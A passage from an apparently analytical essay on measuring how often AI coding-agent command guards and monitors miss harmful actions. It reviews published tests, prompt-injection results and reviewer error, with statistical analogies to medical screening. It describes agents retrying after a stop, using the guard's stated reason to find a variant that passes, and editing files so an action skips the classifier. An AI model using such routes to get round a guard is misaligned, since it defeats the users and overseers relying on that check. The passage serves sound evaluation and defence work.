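The closest match to the invented month is a study of searches for child abuse material. Latapy, Magnien and Fournier (2012), in *Quantifying Paedophile Activity in a Large P2P System*, recorded 107 million searches on a file-sharing network in 2007. Their keyword filter flagged 207,340 of these, or about 0.2%. Experts from police forces and child protection groups reviewed random samples of the flagged and unflagged searches. They found that about 1.4% of the flagged searches were harmless, and that one of 1,000 unflagged searches was for abuse material.

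This is the same count that the company got from its 1,000 allowed commands. Scaled up, it gives about 107,000 missed searches and a miss rate of 34%, but the exact interval for that rate runs from 1% to 74%. Latapy and colleagues judged the estimate too poor to use. They had expected this when they designed the study, because any sample of reasonable size would contain too few misses.

They instead estimated the miss rate from searches made close to flagged ones. For each flagged search, they took the previous and the next search from the same internet address if it came within two hours, because someone who had just looked for abuse material was likely to look for it again. Of 1,000 random searches from this group, the experts judged 754 to be searches for such material, and the filter had missed 185 of those, or 24.5%. The sampling error is about three percentage points either way, less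 than a tenth of the width of the first interval.

The gain in precision comes with some bias. Everyone in the group had made at least one search that the filter caught, so they probably tended to use words on its list. People who always used other words are missing. The researchers therefore called the 24.5% miss rate an underestimate, though they expected it to be fairly close. They also checked how much the miss rate affected their main estimate, the share of all searches that were for abuse material. That share was 0.25% with a miss rate of 24.5%, and only 0.38% with a miss rate of 50%, which they considered far too high.

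That answer was good enough for their purpose, because doubling the miss rate raised the share of harmful searches by only about half. It would be less reassuring to a company that mainly wants to know the miss rate. Reviewing the commands around each stop would find more misses per hour of work than reviewing a random sample, but it would reveal nothing about sessions in which the guard never stopped a command.

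### Where guards differ from patients and documents

A coding agent learns that the guard has stopped its command, often with the reason, and usually looks for another way to finish the task. Tumours and emails, by contrast, don't change in response to a scan or a search. Even the people in the file-sharing study had nothing to react to, because the researchers ran their filter on recorded searches and blocked none of them.

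A guard that stops 80% of harmful commands may therefore stop a smaller share of harmful attempts, as in the earlier example of retries. If the agent can try three times before the guard hands control back to the user, and each try has an independent 20% chance of getting through, at least one will succeed 49% of the time. Real tries aren't independent. The guard may stop every variation of the same command, or the agent may use the guard's stated reason for stopping one variation to find another that gets through.

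Retries also make the file-sharing researchers' shortcut harder to interpret. People who searched again probably used similar words, so the filter did better on their searches than on others. But an agent's next command after a stop is likely to differ from the one the guard caught, so the miss rate near stops could be higher or lower than elsewhere. A company would need a random sample to find out which.

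Lawyers can compare two search terms fairly by running both on the same documents. A company can run two versions of a guard on the same log, as in the earlier example of a relaxed rule, but only the first difference in each session is a fair comparison. If the new version had allowed a command that the old one stopped, the agent would have carried on from there, and the retries in the log might never have happened. The comparison shows which logged commands the new version would stop, but not exactly how many harmful commands would get through if the company switched to it.

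Timing also matters, because a miss may be found too late to correct. Deal Genius handed over the 28 missed documents two months after its elusion test, in time for O2COOL to use them. Most women in the Swiss study had a smear test every year, so a later test could catch a lesion that an earlier one had missed. But a spot check that finds an agent deleted a database last week comes too late to prevent the damage. It is mainly useful for showing how much the guard is missing and what to fix.

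In other respects, guards are easier to measure. Patients can refuse a biopsy, a problem that doesn't arise with logged commands. Reading a command also carries no medical risk, though it may expose private code or data. A company can therefore keep its sample random far more easily than the clinics in Zimbabwe could.

However, sampling fractions from medical studies don't carry over to command guards. The Zimbabwe researchers calculated that, with 9% of women having the disease, they would need to examine more than half of the women who tested negative to get reliable intervals. That share depends on how many women were in the study as well as on how common the disease was. At the omission rate in the invented month, reviewers should expect to find ten misses in about 10,000 allowed commands, whether the guard allowed 99,000 or 10 million. That sample is about a tenth of the allowed commands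 in the first case and one in a thousand in the second.

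## What has been published about the accuracy of deployed command guards

Published miss rates for deployed guards range from under 1% to 81%. Researchers measured each rate by collecting, writing or provoking a set of harmful commands and counting how many the guard let through. Most of the spread comes from differences between those sets.

| Guard | Harmful commands in the test | Where they came from | Missed | Source |
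|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions | Employees denied them or someone flagged them later | 17% | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Claude Code | 1,000 data leaks | Generated for the test | 5.7% | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Claude Code | 1,053 planted commands | Written for an experiment | 11% | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Claude Code | 142 unsafe actions | Agents attempted them on ambiguous tasks | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
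| Codex | Overeager actions | Synthetic | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Prompt injections | Synthetic, three kinds of attack | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

A ready-made set avoids the main weakness of a spot check, which is that reviewers find very few misses. The company in the invented month would have to review about 10,400 random commands from its traffic to find 52 harmful ones. If the 52 real actions in the first row were typical of the company's own harmful commands, the estimated range for its misses would be about 36 to 174, compared with 2.5 to 550 from its 1,000 spot checks. Whether a set is typical depends on how its commands were chosen.

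### Harmful commands that somebody noticed

The 17% miss rate is about 9 misses in 52 commands, with an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The fast filter missed 6.6% of the same set, which is 3.4 commands. The count is fractional presumably because Anthropic averaged several runs, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same command.

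The interval covers only chance. The way the 52 actions got into the set could have pushed the rate in either direction.

The figure could be too high for two reasons. First, a user who denies a command knows what they meant by their request, while the classifier has only what they typed, so denied commands may include many that are unusually hard to judge from the text. Second, if an early version of the guard was already running in some of the sessions, the actions people flagged afterwards would be ones it had allowed. Anthropic doesn't say whether one was running.

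Other factors could make the measured miss rate too low. Anthropic tuned the fast filter on its set of real cases, and apparently used the same set to decide what the classifier should see. Adding the agent's prose and tool outputs made the results worse. Showing only the agent's commands gave the fewest misses, but the guard then stopped things users had plainly asked for. A guard usually does better on the cases its developers used to adjust it than on new ones. People also tend to notice the most obvious dangers, which a guard is more likely to catch.

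Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives an idea of how large this last effect can be. The testers refused only 13.6% of the planted commands, as described earlier. Anthropic also ran its guard on the same commands, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The guard stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the guard allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

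| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Guard stopped** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Guard allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The guard missed 116 of the 1,053 commands (11%), but only 6 of the 143 that testers refused (4%). If Anthropic had built a test set from the refused commands alone, the guard's miss rate would have looked less than half as high. If the commands were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted, so they may not have been independent.

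Anthropic's employees were working on their own projects and may have been more alert than the testers, so the same effect could be weaker among the 52 real actions. Even so, the tester results and the tuning both suggest that 17% is more likely too low than too high for harmful commands in Anthropic's own traffic.

OpenAI has reported a result with the same weakness for a monitor, which, unlike a guard, doesn't decide whether each command may run. The monitor is a model that covers 99.9% of the traffic from OpenAI employees' coding agents, and people review the more serious cases it flags. It flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, along with others they hadn't.

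This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a low miss rate, because it tests the monitor only on behaviour that an employee noticed. Suppose the monitor flagged all 20 cases that employees reported, but only 100 of another 200 that they overlooked. It would have missed none of the reported cases but 100 of the 220 overall, or 45%. The extra cases the monitor actually flagged show that it finds things employees don't, but not how many it misses. The 99.9% is the share of traffic the monitor covers, not the share of bad behaviour it recognises.

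Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also began with a selected group, sessions from May and June 2026 that came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. When the safety pipeline flagged a session, a model graded the severity of the harm from 0 to 10 and, on a second scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The rates given earlier, 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto mode sessions, cover unrequested harm scoring at least 7. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level.

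Aside from the question of how the pipeline chose sessions, the two groups may have had different users and tasks, because auto mode was not yet the general default.

The 2.4% is a share of all flagged auto mode sessions, so it is also not a miss rate, which would be a share of only the sessions in which agents attempted serious harm. Suppose 24 of 1,000 flagged sessions contained serious harm. The guard would have failed in 80% of the sessions with attempts if there were 30 of them, but in 10% if there were 240. Calculating the miss rate would require the share of sessions in which the guard prevented serious harm, which Anthropic did not publish.

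### Harmful commands written for a test

OpenAI tested its guard, Auto-review, on synthetic cases because its own traffic contained too few of the rarer dangers. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help, by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. They don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

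On synthetic prompt injections, Auto-review denied 99.3% of attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. When OpenAI included other kinds of attack, such as deleting or tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The miss rate for prompt injections is therefore 0.7% or 9.8%, depending on which attacks are included. If researchers relabelled the less serious cases as harmless, the 9.8% would fall even though the guard had not changed.

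A third result, 96.1% on a benchmark called MonitoringBench, measures sessions rather than individual commands. Trębacz and colleagues counted a session as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. A guard can therefore score well while missing many harmful commands. If each session contained three harmful commands and the guard had an independent 66% chance of stopping each one, it would stop at least one in about 96% of sessions. A harmful session would also count as caught if the guard stopped only a harmless command in it.

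Anthropic also tested the guard on 1,000 synthetic leaks, many of them disguised. They included web requests carrying sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted repositories and passwords embedded in web addresses. The guard missed 57, which gives an exact interval of 4.3% to 7.3%. This is much narrower than the interval for the 52 real actions, but the two tests measure different things. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined were misjudgements of what the user had agreed to. Leaks rarely test that judgement, because sending a password to an unknown website is dangerous under almost any instructions.

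If Anthropic had mixed the two sets, it could have reported any miss rate between 5.7% and 17%, depending on the proportions. The miss rate on any test set that combines several kinds of harm depends on the mix in the same way. A company could in principle apply a published rate for each kind of harm to its own traffic, but it would need to know how common each kind is among its harmful commands. It can't learn this from the stopped commands alone, because the guard may miss some kinds much more often than others.

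The planted commands in the tester experiment were all "clearly dangerous", so the guard's 11% miss rate on them may not apply to subtler ones. In Apollo Research's adversarial test, the guard's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, but Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the rate on real traffic.

Some tests measure the agent and its guard together, which makes it hard to tell what the guard contributes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against several models. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against the same models was still only 0.09%, or about 2 of 2,160 attempts. The guard had so few attacks to stop that a very poor one could also have let none through.

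OpenAI's guard, Auto-review, had more attacks to stop in this test. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may account for only part of the improvement. The two companies' results can't be used to compare their guards, because the attacks succeeded against the underlying models at such different rates. Anthropic adds that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

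Constructed tests are better suited to comparing versions of a guard. A developer can run both versions on the same commands, including kinds of harm that have never occurred in real use, and can repeat each case to see whether the verdict changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does this for its own guard, also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe looking for cases that the guard might allow six times and block four. They took such inconsistency as a sign that the guard's instructions were unclear and revised them.

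Cursor also had to relabel or rebuild its test set whenever it changed the kinds of behaviour its guard should recognise. Gomes and McPeak warn that Cursor would otherwise have been testing the current guard against an outdated definition of the problem.

### Why 17% and 81% don't contradict each other

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's guard in April 2026 on requests that were clear in purpose but vague in scope. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts asking an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some prompts named one target exactly. Others used wording such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", or referred to a range of tickets. Similar items belonging to other people or to a different system were always present alongside the targets. The researchers decided in advance which targets each prompt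 authorised, and counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything else.

The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe. The system let 115 of those through, or 81%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% that allows for the grouping of actions within prompts. This figure covers more than the guard's own errors, because 36.8% of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Separating the two kinds of failure gives:

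| Task | Unsafe actions | Skipped the classifier | Classifier allowed | Classifier stopped | Classifier's miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete stored files | 84 | 49 | 29 | 6 | 83% |
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Delete branches | 22 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Restart services | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| **All tasks** | **142** | **51** | **64** | **27** | **70%** |

The guard's miss rate, as defined for the invented month, is therefore 70%. The whole system's miss rate is 81%, and it depends heavily on one task. When agents couldn't find the usual program for deleting stored files, they edited a file in the project folder that listed the stored files, and the test counted that edit as deleting them. The edit could do real damage at a company that controls its systems through such files, but elsewhere an agent might have to run a command to delete the stored files, and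 the classifier would examine that command.

Even the 70% is four times the 17% from real sessions, far too large a gap to be chance in a sample of 52. The difference reflects how hard the commands were to judge. The classifier stopped 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it examined (30%) and 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%), so on these tasks its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether an action was safe. One reason is that the classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, which may be the only evidence of who owns a job. Retries also added to the count of safe actions stopped, because agents sometimes repeated a legitimate restart after the guard had stopped it.

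The overall results were consistent with this. When Ji and colleagues ran the same prompts with permission checks switched off, the agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks, compared with 32.8% in auto mode.

The two studies also defined harm differently. Anthropic's set consists of actions that an employee denied or someone flagged, and that were then selected as examples of dangerous behaviour. Under the fixed rule in the ambiguous tasks, deleting even one unauthorised branch counted as unsafe, however little it mattered. Ji and colleagues say their figure shouldn't be compared directly with the 17%, which they describe as a rate on production traffic. The 17% was measured on 52 actions from real sessions, but these were a curated set, not a sample of that traffic.

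A guard can have both miss rates at once, because each applies to a different group of commands. Its rate for all harmful commands is an average, weighted by how often each kind occurs. If a quarter of the invented company's harmful commands resembled the ambiguous ones and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the guard's overall miss rate would be about 30%:

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 17% ≈ 30%

If half were ambiguous, it would be about 44%. Neither study shows the proportion in ordinary use, and it probably varies between companies. A user who gives precise instructions on a private project creates fewer chances for this kind of mistake than one who asks an agent to tidy up a shared cluster.

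Harm can also be hidden in a program that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* tested 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request led to a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program called "tool", which also replaced a source file with a comment. Neither the request nor the command revealed this. Under auto mode, the tools damaged files in 62.7% of the tasks. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with one that first ran each command in an isolated copy and examined the effects, the figure fell to 6.9%.

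Each dangerous task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command, which separates the information available to the guard from the information it lacked. Auto mode's classifier blocked 3.9% of the twins. A stricter guard given only the text would probably have blocked more of both the dangerous tasks and the twins.

On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, *Shall We Approve?* found harm in 14.8% under auto mode. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because the denominator includes tasks in which the agent never tried anything harmful. Without any guard, in a different agent program, harm occurred in only 19.7% of the tasks, so the guard could have missed most of the harmful commands and still had a rate of about 15%. The researchers also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so neither of their rates measures the guard exactly as Anthropic ships it.

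### The missing random sample

None of these studies shows how often harmful commands get through in ordinary use. Nobody appears to have published a review of randomly chosen commands that a deployed guard allowed.

OpenAI has published enough to show roughly how many misses to expect under certain assumptions. In the snapshot described earlier, Auto-review examined 720 of 10,000 actions and denied 7. If all 7 denials were correct, and the guard caught 90.3% of harmful requests as it did in the synthetic test, then there were 7/0.903 = 7.75 harmful requests. It would have missed about 0.75 of them, or one in every 950 approvals. Other assumptions give very different answers:

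| Correct denials | Share of harmful requests caught | Expected misses in 713 approvals | Approvals per miss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 90.3% | 0.75 | 950 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 0.21 | 3,300 |
| 7 | 50% | 7 | 100 |
| 7 | 30% | 16 | 44 |

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the denials were correct. Trębacz and colleagues measured the overall approval rate, 99.1%, on requests that users had approved by hand in March 2026, so users had approved every request the guard denied in that sample. Some of those denials were probably false alarms, but users who approve nearly everything will sometimes approve a dangerous request.

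At one miss per 950 approvals, reviewers who checked all 713 approvals in the snapshot would find no misses nearly half the time. To expect ten misses, they would need to check about 9,500 approvals. At the snapshot's rates, that many approvals would come from about 133,000 actions. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the proportions depend on how people use the agent and set up the sandbox, so this estimate may not apply to another company.

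Anthropic may already have a suitable set of commands. It measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, so the guard stopped about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the calls, whether they include any that would normally skip the classifier, or whether anyone labelled the ones the guard let through.

The missing labels would hardly affect the false positive rate. If reviewers found that 10 of the calls that passed were harmful, the denominator would fall from 10,000 to 9,990 and the rate would still be 0.4%. But the miss rate can't be calculated without counting those 10 calls. A developer can therefore measure the false positive rate accurately by assuming that every call the guard allowed was harmless, but can't learn anything about misses from the same data.

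If the 10,000 calls were a random sample of what the classifier examines, labelling the calls that passed would give the omission rate directly. Reviewers would find about ten misses if the rate were the same as in the invented month. Combining those misses with the number of harmful calls the guard stopped would give a miss rate for ordinary traffic, with an interval as wide as those calculated earlier for ten misses. Labelling would also show whether the 52 collected cases resembled the harmful commands in everyday use.

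Cursor has come closest to labelling ordinary traffic. Gomes and McPeak report that the company took about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, cut the material down and removed duplicates of common actions, which left 6,122 labelled examples. It then added synthetic cases because the worst dangers seldom appeared in normal use. The labels cover both actions the guard should allow and actions it should stop, so Cursor could use the set to find misses, but it hasn't published a miss rate from it.

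It reports that the guard stops about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Auto-review in Codex denies about 1% of the requests it examines. The difference doesn't show which guard is more accurate or even stricter, because each product sends a different selection of commands to its guard.

Even if Cursor published a miss rate, it wouldn't come from a random sample, because removing duplicates from the labelled set changes how much each kind of command counts. Suppose the invented company removed duplicates from its log, and an agent stuck in a loop had produced 60 identical misses. Those would become one example, and so would 5,000 identical test runs. The omission rate among the remaining examples could be higher or lower than the true rate. The company could correct this by recording how many times each command occurred and weighting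 it accordingly, provided every copy deserved the same label.

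## What happens when the reviewer is wrong

Every estimate so far was calculated as if the reviewer were always right. Suppose instead that the company's reviewer recognises 80% of harmful commands and mistakenly labels 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. This reviewer would judge 99.5% of the allowed commands correctly, but the spot check would give an estimated miss rate of about 59% when the true rate is 20%.

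### Why a few false alarms outweigh the misses

The guard allowed 100 harmful commands and 98,900 harmless ones. A reviewer who judged them all would correctly label 80 of the harmful commands as harmful and wrongly label about 494 of the harmless ones as harmful, 574 in total. Scaling up the results from a random sample gives the same total on average. With 400 harmful commands stopped, the estimated miss rate is 574 / (574 + 400), or 59%.

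In a sample of 1,000 commands, the reviewer would judge about six to be harmful, and five of those would be harmless. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. After 10,000 reviews, with about 58 commands judged harmful, the exact interval for the miss rate would run from 52% to 65%.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless commands that the reviewer marks as harmful. The table assumes that the reviewer still recognises 80% of harmful commands.

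| Reviewer's false alarm rate | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 80 | 17% |
| 0.02% | 100 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 179 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 574 | 59% |
| 1% | 1,069 | 73% |

A reviewer who overlooks harmful commands can lower the estimate by 100 at most, because the guard allowed only 100. Mistaking harmless commands for harmful ones can raise it much more, because there are 98,900 harmless commands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which estimates how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the detected violations are false. Even a reviewer who overlooks a tenth of the real violations would then overstate the total by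 90%.

The remedy is to have a second, more careful person recheck every command that the reviewer judged harmful. In a sample of 1,000, that means about six commands, so the second person can spend an hour on each. If the second person is always right, the false alarms disappear and the estimate falls to 80 misses, or 17%.

The remaining error comes from harmful commands that the reviewer passed, which nobody looks at again. This is verification bias on a smaller scale, because only the commands the reviewer flags get a careful check. The error would cancel if the same reviewer also judged the stopped commands and recognised 80% of the harmful ones, since 80 / (80 + 320) is 20%. But harmful commands that got past the guard are probably harder to judge than those it stopped.

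### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows how often its reviewer makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the estimate without an adjudicator. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. Let *p* be the true omission rate, *s* the share of harmful commands that the reviewer recognises, *f* the reviewer's false alarm rate, and *q* the share of all reviewed commands that the reviewer condemns. The condemned commands are either harmful ones recognised or harmless ones condemned by mistake:

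*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the invented month, *q* is 0.580%, *f* is 0.5% and *s* is 80%. The formula gives 0.080% / 79.5%, or 0.101%, which corresponds to the correct count of 100 misses.

That calculation used the exact value of *q*, which a sample only estimates. In a sample of 1,000, each additional condemned command raises the corrected estimate by about 125 misses:

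| Condemned in a sample of 1,000 | Corrected number of misses | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | −125 | impossible |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 125 | 24% |
| 7 | 249 | 38% |
| 8 | 374 | 48% |

About 31% of samples would give a negative estimate of the number of misses, and another 17% would give exactly zero. The correction is unstable because it subtracts the false alarm rate from an observed rate that is nearly equal to it, and the small difference is mostly chance. Software often replaces a negative result with zero, which hides the problem. According to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, the corrected count becomes meaningless when about one record in a thousand is a true case, unless the classifier almost never raises a false alarm.

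The company also has to estimate the false alarm rate, *f*. If it reviewed every allowed command but believed *f* was 0.4% instead of 0.5%, it would calculate 224 misses and a miss rate of 36%. If it believed *f* was 0.6%, it would calculate a negative number of misses. Estimating *f* to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 harmless commands with trustworthy labels. A company that can produce that many labels could use them for the spot check.

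The correction works much better when harm is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned add-ons for AI agents and flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. In a validation set of 200, the scanner caught 52 of 63 vulnerable add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 5.8%. The corrected share was 26.5%. With so few false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, but across that range the corrected share would fall only from 29% to 21%.

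Correcting for missed failures doesn't work when the reviewer reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checks customer conversations with a transaction agent and recognises only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one set of conversations, the model reported no failures. Dividing zero by 20% still gives zero, even though the model may have been unable to recognise the failures in that set. People had to read the conversations to find out whether there were any.

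With adjudication, *f* is effectively zero and the formula simplifies to *p* = *q*/*s*. The company then needs only *s*, the share of harmful commands that its reviewer recognises.

### People looking for something rare

Reviewers who do well on a test full of harmful commands may do worse on real traffic, where only one command in a thousand is harmful. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

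Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 as a single set. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary screening than the six did when half of the mammograms showed cancer.

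*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat too high.

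Most of these studies put targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport baggage and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items. Inattention may be part of the reason. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays.

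The evidence comes from people searching images, and judging commands could work differently. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories, such as threatening and harmless. When one category became rare and participants weren't told whether they were right, they began to include borderline items in it. With feedback, they became stricter about what they included, as in the image searches. Reviewers of commands seldom get feedback, so they might label more harmless commands as harmful when harmful ones become rarer.

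The company can influence how readily its reviewers label a command harmful. If an adjudicator checks every command they label harmful, reviewers should use that label whenever they are in doubt. Suppose this raised the share of harmful commands they recognise from 80% to 95% and their false alarm rate from 0.5% to 2%. The adjudicator would check about 21 commands per 1,000 instead of six, and the estimated miss rate would be 19% instead of 17%.

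The company already mixes stopped commands into the queue to hide the guard's verdict. This also raises the share of harmful commands in the queue, to about 13% when 500 stopped commands are mixed with 1,000 allowed ones.

### Known harmful commands in the queue

The company can measure how many harmful commands its reviewers overlook by planting some that it already knows are harmful. If it hides 50 among the 1,000 sampled commands and the reviewers recognise 40, they catch about 80% of harmful commands, with an exact interval of 66% to 90%. Dividing the adjudicated estimate of 80 misses by 0.8 gives 100 misses. The limits of the interval give 89 and 121 misses, or miss rates of 18% and 23%, so 50 planted commands are enough to keep this uncertainty small compared with the sampling error.

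Airports do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, mandatory in many countries, that projects pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. The system tells screeners at once when they have found a projected threat, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

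Planted items can also change how people search. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. For 50 students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among the ordinary ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The other 52 got 50 extra displays in a single block, with a T in half of them. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, with almost no additional false alarms. A second experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit was greater for whichever kind the researchers planted more often. Planting only deletions in a review queue might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a leaked password.

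Chen and Howe (2016) got a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which compared two protocols with roughly equal workloads. In one, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, but the researchers added enough images with known targets to raise the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. The added images led to more hits but also more false alarms, and the researchers found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. They advised against a clinical trial. Adding known targets could still be worthwhile in a spot check, because an adjudicator can remove the false alarms.

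The planted commands must resemble the harmful commands the guard misses. The easiest source is the 400 harmful commands it stopped, but reviewers will probably find those easier to recognise than the ones it let through, because the guard recognised them too. Misses found through complaints or incident investigations are closer to what the company needs, though they over-represent harm that somebody noticed. Commands written for the purpose may be unconvincing or not harmful at all.

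Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, found that people often disagree with the label on a planted item. They audited a system that put deliberate errors into invented Japanese care notes. Reviewers accepted 22 of the 31 planted errors they checked, rejected 9, and added 79 errors of their own. The system had stored the planted errors as if a model had detected them, so its scoring program could have reported 71% precision and 22% recall for a model even though nobody had kept any output from one.

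Chang and Zhu recommend separate records for what someone planted, what a model detected, how people judged it and what they found themselves. A guard team needs separate records too. If the company counted the 40 planted commands that reviewers recognised along with one real miss, it would estimate about 3,900 misses. An adjudicator should also confirm each planted command before the company uses it.

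### Model reviewers and the errors they share with the guard

A language model can review far more commands than people can. Pinterest's model labels over a million items a day, about 100 times as many as its human reviewers do, and Dobi and colleagues report that each label costs about 95% less. At that price, the company could have a model review all 99,000 allowed commands.

This would eliminate the sampling error but not the reviewer's errors. A model that caught 80% of harmful commands and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones would flag about 574 commands every time. If people checked all 574, they would confirm 80 harmful commands that the guard had let through, but they would not find the other 20, because the model had not flagged them.

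The hidden share could be much larger if the model fails on the same commands as the guard. The guard is also a language model, and many of its misses come from concluding that the user had agreed to something. A reviewer built on a similar model and reading the same transcript may well reach the same conclusion. Suppose it recognises 95% of the harmful commands that the guard stopped but only 30% of those it allowed. After adjudication, the company would find 30 misses and 380 harmful stops, a miss rate of 7%. If the company tested the reviewer with planted commands taken from the stops, it would estimate that the reviewer recognises 95% of all harmful commands, so correcting for reviewer error would hardly change the 7% figure.

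The Zimbabwe study described earlier is a well-documented medical case of shared errors. It tested visual inspection of the cervix against colposcopy, in which a doctor looks at the cervix through a magnifying instrument. Both methods rely on seeing the same white patches after a wash with acetic acid. *Visual inspection with acetic acid as a cervical cancer test* (Gaffikin, McGrath and colleagues, 2007) reanalysed the data without assuming that the doctors were right, and instead inferred who was ill from the pattern of agreement among four tests. The two visual methods agreed with each other more than they would have if the disease were the only thing linking their results.

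In the statistical model that Gaffikin and colleagues preferred, colposcopy with biopsy caught only 63% of serious disease, and the estimated sensitivity of visual inspection fell slightly, from 78% to 74%. Another model that fitted the data about as well gave estimates of 25% for colposcopy with biopsy and 64% for visual inspection. Comparing several imperfect reviewers can reveal that they share errors, but the estimated size of those errors depends on the model chosen.

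A reviewer model from a different developer, with access to the tool outputs that the guard didn't receive, is less likely to repeat the guard's mistakes. Human reviewers still have to check a random sample of the commands that both the guard and the reviewer model passed. In the example, there would be about 98,500 such commands and only 70 would be harmful, so the company would again be searching for very rare commands, and a sample of 1,000 would contain no harmful ones about half the time.

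### What it costs to correct a model reviewer

Choi and colleagues compared correcting a model's judgements with having people label a random sample. They had eight language models judge one another's answers to the same benchmark questions, giving 56 pairs of a judge and a model being judged, and calculated how many human labels each approach would need for the same precision. Measuring and correcting the judge's errors needed fewer labels than random sampling for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, which has text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

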